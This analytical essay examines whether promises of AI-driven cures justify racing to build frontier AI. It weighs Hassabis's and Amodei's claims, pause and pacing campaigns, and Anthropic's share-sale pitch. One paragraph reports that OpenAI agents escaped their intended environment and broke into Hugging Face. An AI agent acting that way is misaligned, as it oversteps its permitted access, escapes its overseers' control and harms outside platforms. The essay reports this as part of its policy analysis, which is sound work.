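# The Promise of Faster Science as a Justification for Frontier AI Development

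## The argument from faster science to faster AI

In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said in a CBS News television interview that AI could put the end of disease within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company is building tools that could one day help to cure cancer. A clip of him saying so appears in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology whose speakers dispute such claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) lists two members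 of the US cabinet, Doug Burgum and Chris Wright, among the people who expect AI to cure cancer or to make most cancers manageable.

Statements like these are science promises, which are public claims that frontier AI will bring scientific or medical progress far faster than would otherwise happen. Frontier development means training and releasing AI models more capable than any that exist. Science promises matter to the politics of AI because they give a reason to do this quickly. If the next model brings a cure closer, holding it back seems to mean more deaths.

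Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of several names developers use for what they are trying to build, is AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, though companies define it differently. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that this effectively describes replacing workers. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car, but they narrowed the idea to work at a computer when robotics fell behind, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI. In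 September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of its arrival, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, but whether they were right depended partly on the definition used.

Amodei dislikes the term and uses "powerful AI" instead. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies at once, at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

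### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause was not meant to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, so hospitals and scientific laboratories would have kept the tools they had.

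The institute's next big appeal went further. On 22 October 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban would have no set end date. It would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, objected only to superintelligence and expressed hope that AI tools would help solve the world's most pressing problems.

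By July 2026 the demand was coming from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They feared that AI would soon do AI research by itself, and that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, and the employees asked for the ability to do this if it proved necessary. Many of them had no doubts about AI's benefits. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in his comment that these would range from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos, and that obtaining them safely required tools for pacing.

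The debate intensified that autumn. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier work. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he called a gamble with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answered that the United States could not pause because China would not. Amodei's essay, published the same month, proposed slowing down.

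On 29 September President Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily accepted outside evaluators and board oversight, and the president called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that the industry should slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on 1 December that governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

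Lifland's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), gives estimates of how much different pacing measures would delay AI, and they vary widely. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. His group's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It also suggests that postponing a single training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These model estimates are very uncertain, but anyone who opposes "slowing AI" on behalf of patients still has to say which measure they mean.

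### Forecast, promise and justification

Public statements about AI and science mix different kinds of claims. The simplest is a forecast that AI will speed up science, which doesn't commit the forecaster or anyone else to making that happen. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, is mostly a forecast. Amodei hedges it by calling the essay's contents guesses, counting the years only from when powerful AI already exists, and describing a world in which everything goes right.

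In the strict sense, a promise commits someone to bringing about a result. Altman came closer to this when he said that OpenAI was working to build the tools. We can ask what a company is spending to keep a promise and what happens if it fails, but these would be odd questions to ask about a forecast.

The justification is that AI development should be fast because the benefits are so large. Tristan Harris, a critic who hosts the Center for Humane Technology podcast, describes the reasoning more bluntly than the companies tend to. On this reasoning, if superintelligent AI really can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down, even because of serious risks, is in effect letting people die. Amodei cites AI's benefits as a reason against stopping, alongside his wish to keep authoritarian states from getting there first and his belief that safe development is possible, but he does not treat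 this as an argument for full speed. Bessent's case was about China and had nothing to do with medicine, so it would stand even if every promise about science failed.

People who use the same words, such as "curing cancer", may be forecasting different things, so evidence for one forecast may not support another. As Demsas points out, Hassabis is thinking of tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which can speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to treat his dog's tumour. Amodei is thinking of models that build better models until one is capable enough to cure cancer.

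### The five premises

For a science promise to justify speed, five claims have to hold.

1. Acceleration: frontier AI greatly speeds up discovery.
2. Delivery: the discoveries soon become treatments and technologies.
3. Need for the frontier: existing or specialised systems would not suffice.
4. Distribution: the public receives the gains.
5. Cost of delay: waiting loses more than it saves.

The conclusion is that frontier development should go ahead quickly.

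The dispute over the first premise is about the word "greatly". Even sharp critics of the companies grant that AI helps scientists, but they argue about how much and in which fields. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute and Harris's guest on the podcast, accepts that more capable models bring more progress in mathematics and physics, where researchers know the rules. She doubts that the same holds for biology, which has no comparable first principles to reason from. AI could therefore greatly speed up number theory without doing the same for oncology.

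The time one discovery takes to reach patients (latency) is easily confused with the number of discoveries that reach them each year (throughput). Suppose that a drug needs ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy, and that AI triples the number of good candidates starting out this year. In ten years, three times as many drugs may arrive, if there are enough trials to test them. Somebody who falls ill next year gains nothing, because only lower latency would help that person. Amodei accepts that intelligence cannot remove all of the delay, since experiments take time and scientists must repeat them, and he puts much of his hope in running many experiments at once.

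The third premise distinguishes frontier AI from other AI. Javorsky's examples of AI that already works in medicine are models that read mammograms, predict whether a compound is toxic or help surgeons find the edge of a tumour. She says that start-ups and universities build these on carefully chosen data, and that none of them is a step towards superintelligence. Aguirre likewise asks whether new medicines require AGI or only AI. Both work for or helped to found the organisation behind the 2023 letter, so their position is expected, but the point is fair because a pause on frontier training would leave specialised tools untouched. Defenders of the premise need to show that general systems will do something the specialised ones cannot. Amodei has such a capability in mind when he describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing the data.

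A cure can be discovered and brought to market without reaching most of the patients who need it. Antiviral drugs cure about 95 per cent of the people with hepatitis C who take them, but around two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to the coverage that Demsas collects. Price, insurance or control over the technology could also keep patients from getting a cure that AI finds. Amodei is more hopeful, arguing that people generally do get to use drugs once they are developed.

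That leaves the harm from delay, meaning the lives and welfare lost because benefits arrive later. It depends on pass-through, the share of a delay in frontier development that becomes a delay in the promised benefits. If a six-month pause postpones a cure by six months, pass-through is complete. If the cure would have spent those months waiting for trial results anyway, pass-through may be close to zero. One then has to weigh the loss against whatever the extra time would save. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. So the answer may change from year to year even for one person. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* made an early version of the case against waiting. One reader replied that people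 do not need AGI to cure cancer and can choose a middle course between racing and stopping, which disputes the third premise.

The argument is more demanding than it sounds because it needs all five premises, so showing that the first is likely is not enough to establish the conclusion. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the five were independent, they would all hold about one time in three. They are not independent, though, since a system good enough to find many drugs might also design better trials, which would help delivery. The premises can also be partly true, and a very large benefit could make up for a moderate chance of getting it.

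### Accepting the science and rejecting the speed

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2026, at 35, she wrote in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that surgeons had just removed her ovaries. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and she would cheer the arrival of more powerful systems if a cure were their only result. She still wants them to come later, because their effects reach far beyond medicine and the institutions that should manage those effects are not ready.

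Pierson accepts the acceleration premise only in a mild form, since she does not expect a cure for cancer soon and thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they have. Amodei accepts it in a very strong form. He also wants frontier development to slow down, though by less than a pause would require. People can disagree by decades about when cancer will be cured and still agree on slowing down, because the last premise, which persuades both Pierson and Amodei, treats the date of a cure as only one consideration.

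For this reason, "AI will benefit science" and "frontier AI must be built quickly" require different evidence. To support the first claim, one can count discoveries, compare laboratories that use AI with those that do not, and follow new drugs through their trials. The second requires comparisons between frontier models and cheaper specialised ones, estimates of pass-through, facts about who gets access, and some account of what developers would do with extra time. AlphaFold is among the best evidence for the first claim, but it can count against the second because it is a specialised system.

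Critics of the companies suspect that science promises often serve as rhetorical insulation, the use of a promised benefit to deflect criticism or restraint without answering the objection. Mentioning a benefit is not enough to justify that charge. A developer who tells Pierson that cancer patients are waiting, and argues that their lives outweigh the dangers she fears, is making a cost-of-delay argument that she can examine and dispute. A developer who mentions only the waiting patients has not answered her objection.

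## Google DeepMind: science as the reason for building general AI

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a two-part plan: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, traces the plan to the company's first day. Solving intelligence means building AGI, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. The second step starts with science. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that the ultimate goal was to build AI, understand the mind and then use AI to understand science, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*. He said that if AGI arrived, he would like to work out the next level of physics with it and some great human scientists.

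Hassabis sees general AI as a means to science. He reasons that a system able to do research could work on any disease, and on fusion or gravity as well. He therefore starts with that ability, whereas a company that wanted to cure diseases would normally start with a particular disease.

His test for AGI is scientific too. In a published conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, he proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). This makes part of the formula true by definition, since a system that could do Einstein's work would advance physics. This leaves open when anyone will build such a system, and whether medicine is held back by a lack of that kind of thinking.

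### Root-node problems

Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving a "root node" problem opens up new branches of research. He counts protein folding as one of these problems, and his other candidates are fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics.

Importance alone does not make a problem suitable for AI. In the same conversation, Hassabis gave three conditions for tackling one with today's techniques:

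1. The problem can be put as a search through an enormous number of combinations, too many to check one by one.
2. There is enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more.
3. There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system.

The board game Go meets all three. It has about 10^170 possible positions, so no computer can examine them all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016, learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, and Hassabis describes the solution in the same way, as learning the patterns and then searching a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

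He suspects that this works for much of nature. Things that have evolved and survived, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure, so a neural network should be able to learn it. He says that perhaps most natural systems can eventually be learned. He calls this a hunch, but much of his argument depends on it, because it is his reason for expecting other fields to see the same success as protein research.

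The tree metaphor makes the promise larger but less direct. Solving one root problem may lead to thousands of discoveries by people who had no part in solving it, which is a good reason to start there. But solving it doesn't cure anyone by itself, so the benefit depends on which discoveries follow and how long they take.

### AlphaFold as evidence

Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Knowing the shape helps researchers understand a disease or design a drug that attaches to the protein. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over three or four decades, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. Biologists had also been trying for fifty years to compute the shape from the amino acid sequence alone, which is called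 protein structure prediction.

By 2020, AlphaFold 2 had learned from known protein structures and could predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein within seconds, accurately enough for experimental scientists to use. Over about a year, DeepMind predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The Nobel committee said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2.

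AI has already done something of great value to biology, and few promises of faster science have such strong evidence. Hassabis also acknowledges the result's limits. AlphaFold 2 predicts a static structure, while biology is always moving. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, two at a time, but a cell depends on cascades of interactions among many. He next wants to model a single biological pathway, then a simple cell such as yeast, and eventually a whole organism. He has wanted a "virtual cell" for more than twenty years, because researchers could explore ideas on it far faster than in the laboratory, which they would then use to check the results.

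Manyika calls AlphaFold the first "proof point" for using AI to solve science. The inference is that if one specialised system could solve a fifty-year-old problem, a general one will solve many more. AlphaGo gives this some support, since a similar approach worked on two very different problems, playing a board game and predicting protein structures.

But the inference also assumes that other important problems resemble protein folding, and many do not meet Hassabis's own conditions. Researchers seeking a cure for Alzheimer's disease do not have 150,000 worked examples to train a system on, and it is hard to say what single quantity the system should minimise. A general system might get around this by designing experiments and collecting the missing data itself, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence that one will, because AlphaFold never did that.

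AlphaFold also solved a problem that biologists had already posed. Hassabis thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and early in 2026 he said that AI systems could not yet do this. For general AI to transform science in the way he describes, it would have to find root problems as well as solve them. The record of general models is a better guide than AlphaFold to whether it can. Hassabis mentions Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had set those questions too.

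### A nearer AGI and an undated cure

Hassabis has steadily shortened his forecast for AGI. For a long time he said it was five to ten years away. Early in 2026 he said three to five years, and in October, two to three. But although he gave a date for his promise about disease in 2025, he gives none in his main written statements of 2026.

In a November 2024 commentary for Fortune, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wrote that the world might be on the threshold of a "golden age of discovery". They expected human ingenuity to overcome the difficulties "with enough time and care". Hassabis was much bolder in the CBS interview of April 2025, where he gave a ten-year horizon for ending disease and spoke of "radical abundance", by which he meant an end to scarcity. That June he told Wired (2025) that AI promised new cures and new sources of energy, but that it could be very bad if the first systems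 were unsafe or had the wrong values. The same month, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported his claim that AGI would let people start colonising the galaxy in 2030.

Hassabis is more restrained in his conversation with Manyika, published early in 2026. When asked which benefits he most wanted to see, he put curing diseases first, especially those that most affect poorer parts of the world, and he gave no year. "Radical abundance" came up only when Manyika asked what they would be discussing in 2050. Hassabis hoped that by then the field would have brought AGI safely into the world.

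Hassabis's longest statement on policy, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, came in July. He wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. On medicine, he promised only that it would help accelerate drug discovery. He now described abundance as something "we could even reach", and he said all of these benefits depended on building and deploying AGI responsibly. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that people might begin to feel the benefits of AI in their own lives, starting with health. He expected hard problems but didn't think any were insurmountable.

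Some of the difference comes from the setting, because television interviewers ask for predictions and an essay on regulation doesn't require them. It may also reflect Hassabis's experience running Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind spun out in 2021 and that was still preparing for its first human trial in October. A reader who hears that AGI is two or three years off and will be the ultimate tool for medicine can easily infer a date for the end of disease, even though Hassabis no longer gives one.

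His view of how scientists will use AI also fits poorly with his AGI forecast. In the conversation with Manyika, he expected AI to remain a tool for "the next decade or so", making researchers perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient while people still supplied the hypotheses. But he was already telling people to expect AGI within about five years, and he would only call a system AGI if it could come up with important hypotheses itself. If AI is still a tool in the mid-2030s, the great acceleration of science will come later than his AGI dates imply.

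### Hassabis on pace

None of these statements is a call for faster AI development. Speaking to Manyika, Hassabis contrasted the scientific method with a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. He said the hacker approach was amazing for progress but thought it wrong for such a consequential technology. At the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June 2026, he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and said he feared a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories.

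Hassabis goes further in the July essay. He writes that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to do it, and that they are not giving themselves that time and space now. He admits that the race brings the benefits sooner. This is as close as he gets to arguing that delay does harm, and he still favors caution.

His remedy is an American standards body, which the industry would largely pay for and the federal government would oversee. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories. Hassabis hopes that other countries would then agree on shared standards. In an interview for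 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026.

A 30-day review would barely delay a cure. The slowdown could delay one much more, but Hassabis does not say what would trigger it or how long it might last. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

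When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied for the company. He told the Financial Times that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). His response was friendly but did not commit the company to anything.

In October Hassabis sounded warier of government. He told the Wall Street Journal that rushing to regulate a technology nobody fully understands would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. In July he had given the same lack of understanding as his reason for going carefully. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to fixed laws, since his standards body would update its tests about every quarter. But they leave little to hold developers back until that body exists.

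Hassabis also has less say over Google's schedule than he did. In August he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, as ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reported. The change followed delays to models and a run of prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). While he was still chief executive, Hassabis gave a reason for speed that was commercial and unrelated to patients: "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*.

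He wants to build AGI to advance science, and he attributes the speed of its development to competition. He also told the Wall Street Journal, as 程 reports, that curing serious diseases is the best way to get the public to accept AI. He may well be right about public opinion, but a new drug would not make it any easier to control the self-improving systems he warns about in his essay.

For comparison with the other developers, his position in late 2026 was as follows:

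- Promise: faster drug discovery and cures, clean energy, new materials and possibly an end to scarcity.
- Date: AGI in two to three years, with no current date for the end of disease.
- Conditions: developers build and deploy AGI responsibly, and governments and laboratories coordinate on safety.
- Beneficiaries: everyone, with particular concern for diseases of the poor, though he does not explain how the benefits would reach them.
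- Pace: more time than the race now allows, and a coordinated slowdown if the risks demand it, but no call for an immediate pause.

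## Anthropic: a century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and he explains the steps behind that estimate so readers can accept some and reject others. His argument is closer to a calculation than that of Hassabis, who rests his hopes for medicine on AlphaFold and a hunch about nature.

The five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The essay assumes that it will come reasonably soon, so the essay is not evidence that it will.

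### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei rejects two extreme views. The first is that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days. The second is that slow experiments and social obstacles already hold science back so much that extra intelligence would add very little.

To find a position in between, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that can run short when intelligence is plentiful:

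- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even enormous computing power predicts only slightly further ahead.
- Human constraints. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's unwillingness to change their habits.
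- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

In biology, he expects the first three to be the main obstacles, along with human constraints once trials begin. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around most of these limits, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He also applies the framework to AI that builds better AI, which he thinks will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because an even smarter system would still have to wait for the same experiments.

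The framework helps show where a forecast could fail. But it does not produce a numerical forecast, because Amodei never measures how much each factor limits biology, and he calls the list a guess.

### From one great discovery a year to ten

Amodei bases his estimate on his view that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He believes that biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers, and that powerful AI would supply the talent.

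He argues mostly from history that talent is the scarce input. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money was not the main limit. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could work on many of them at once.

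This is real evidence, but Amodei chose the examples, and some of it has other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery usually gets more money, staff and equipment for the next, so repeated success is not evidence of skill alone. Amodei also says that a lack of support from other scientists often held discoveries back for years, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. AI could still help by pursuing ideas that committees turn down, if somebody pays for the experiments.

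The figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress are his own estimates, which he hedges with "perhaps" and "arguably". If the great discoveries account for exactly half of progress, AI makes them ten times as fast, and everything else continues at today's pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. A decade would then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Reaching the full century depends on his further claim that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the great discoveries.

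Amodei is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average rate as a hundred in one, so his objection is to the short timescale rather than the rate. He thinks experiments need a certain number of rounds, however clever the researcher is. This sets a minimum time for progress, but the amount of progress possible in that time may be very large.

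Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug with a large effect would show it sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He therefore allows about a year per drug and a few attempts at each problem. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, since it generalises from vaccines approved during a pandemic.

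### What a compressed century would contain

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century" and lists what it might include. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and prevent most genetic ones. Cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95 per cent or more. People would stop developing Alzheimer's disease, though existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He says most mental illness could probably be cured, but notes that he is not an expert in psychiatry. The human lifespan might double to 150 years.

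He bases several of these on past trends. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, so he says that human scientists were already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, they would fall by about 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and would take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 per cent. To reach his figure for cancer, AI would therefore have to improve on the trend as well as compress it.

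The historical trend is even weaker support for Amodei's prediction that lifespan could double. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, largely because fewer children died. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem, but he still extrapolates from the trend. He adds that nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within ten years, because nobody would have lived that long yet.

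He writes that the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details, and he hopes that a group of specialists will write a better version. Near the end, he says he does not know whether the world he describes is realistic.

He also explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits before. He thought market forces would bring many of them anyway, whereas people could still do a lot about the risks. Executives who talked about the wonders of AI could look like propagandists, or seem to be distracting people from the dangers. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what one already owns.

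### From an essay to a share sale

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei widened the claim beyond biology. If people overcame the main dangers, he wrote, they would likely get a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade. The prediction introduces a discussion of what might still go wrong, and his first example is medical progress so rapid that people alter human biology in harmful ways. In a footnote, he adds that many of powerful AI's effects on society, good and bad, may come a few years after the technology itself.

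Inside Anthropic, the 2024 essay had become a reason to start projects. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that Jonah Cool, who runs the company's life sciences partnerships, named the essay as an inspiration when Anthropic announced its work with the two American research institutes. Scientists at the institutes were using agents built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse and annotate data and to coordinate research. These agents may save them a lot of time, but they fall well short of the virtual biologist that Amodei's forecast depends on.

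By August, Amodei was conceding on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He said that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people thought deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". An OpenAI employee doubted that even curing cancer would win people over, because drug companies produce new treatments all the time and the public still distrusts them.

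A month later, in the essay that proposed slowing the industry down, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its page for investors displays a sentence from the founders' letter saying that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". The letter names cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases as diseases AI could potentially cure.

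On 10 November the company released a video for investors, which is about 42 minutes long according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In it Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He also said that people could create an "age of miracles" if they did this right, and that the company that handled the risks well would earn society's trust. Constantin's *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (2026) reported the remarks and the reaction of Germany's former health minister, who called the timetable impossible.

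| Statement | Promise | Date | Condition | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Everything goes right | General readers |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A century of scientific and economic progress | Within a decade | People overcome the main risks | Policymakers, companies and the public |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Cures for most major diseases | The next 5 to 10 years | Stated as something AI could do, in a case for slowing down | The AI industry and the public |
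| Founders' letter, October 2026 | Cures for major diseases within reach | None attached | AI is managed well | Investors |
| Share-sale video, November 2026 | An end to four kinds of disease | Less than a decade | "If we do this right" | Investors |

The predicted dates have hardly changed. In 2024 Amodei said that the cures might arrive seven to twelve years later if AI advanced quickly, which meant 2031 to 2036. The September wording covers the same years, and the video's deadline is late 2036. But the 2024 dates assumed that powerful AI would come early. In June 2026 it had still not come, and Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thought it likely if the trend in AI capabilities continued for another year or two. Adding the original five to ten years to that gives roughly 2032 to 2038. The video's deadline falls before the end of this range, unless Amodei had decided by November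 that powerful AI already existed.

The promise also became simpler. The essay allowed for some rare cancers that nobody could cure and for Alzheimer's patients whose brains would not recover, so these diseases would be much rarer but not relics. The sentence about the four diseases has only one hedge, "I think", and the condition about doing things right comes later, with the remark about miracles.

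The change of audience matters too. In 2024 Amodei had worried about appearing to promote his own financial interests, and two years later he was making the promise to people deciding whether to buy his company's shares. Constantin had noted in August that the expected price depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in future. That does not make the forecast false. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still thought the company was playing down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal business.

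One piece of evidence in the filing bears directly on the 2024 argument. In a passage quoted in Turner (2026), *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Anthropic says it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a new tool, perhaps for gene editing. Amodei would count a new way to edit genes among his great discoveries. This is only a candidate so far, and meeting the forecast would require about ten successful discoveries a year. The letter's other examples are more modest, such as cutting the time to write up a clinical trial from months to minutes.

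### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic warns that AI could cause human extinction, so it has to explain why it builds AI. Amodei argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian states would continue, and he sees no way to make them stop. He also thinks that giving up the technology would mean giving up its benefits, including cures for diseases.

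The promised benefits are a weaker reason for Anthropic to build frontier AI than they seem. By Amodei's own account, if Anthropic alone refused, its competitors would still develop the technology and bring many of the benefits. The world would lose them altogether only if every country stopped, which he considers impossible. His main reason for building is that somebody will, and he would rather it were a careful company in a democracy. The promise of cures is a stronger argument against a worldwide ban, because the ban's supporters have to say what they would give up.

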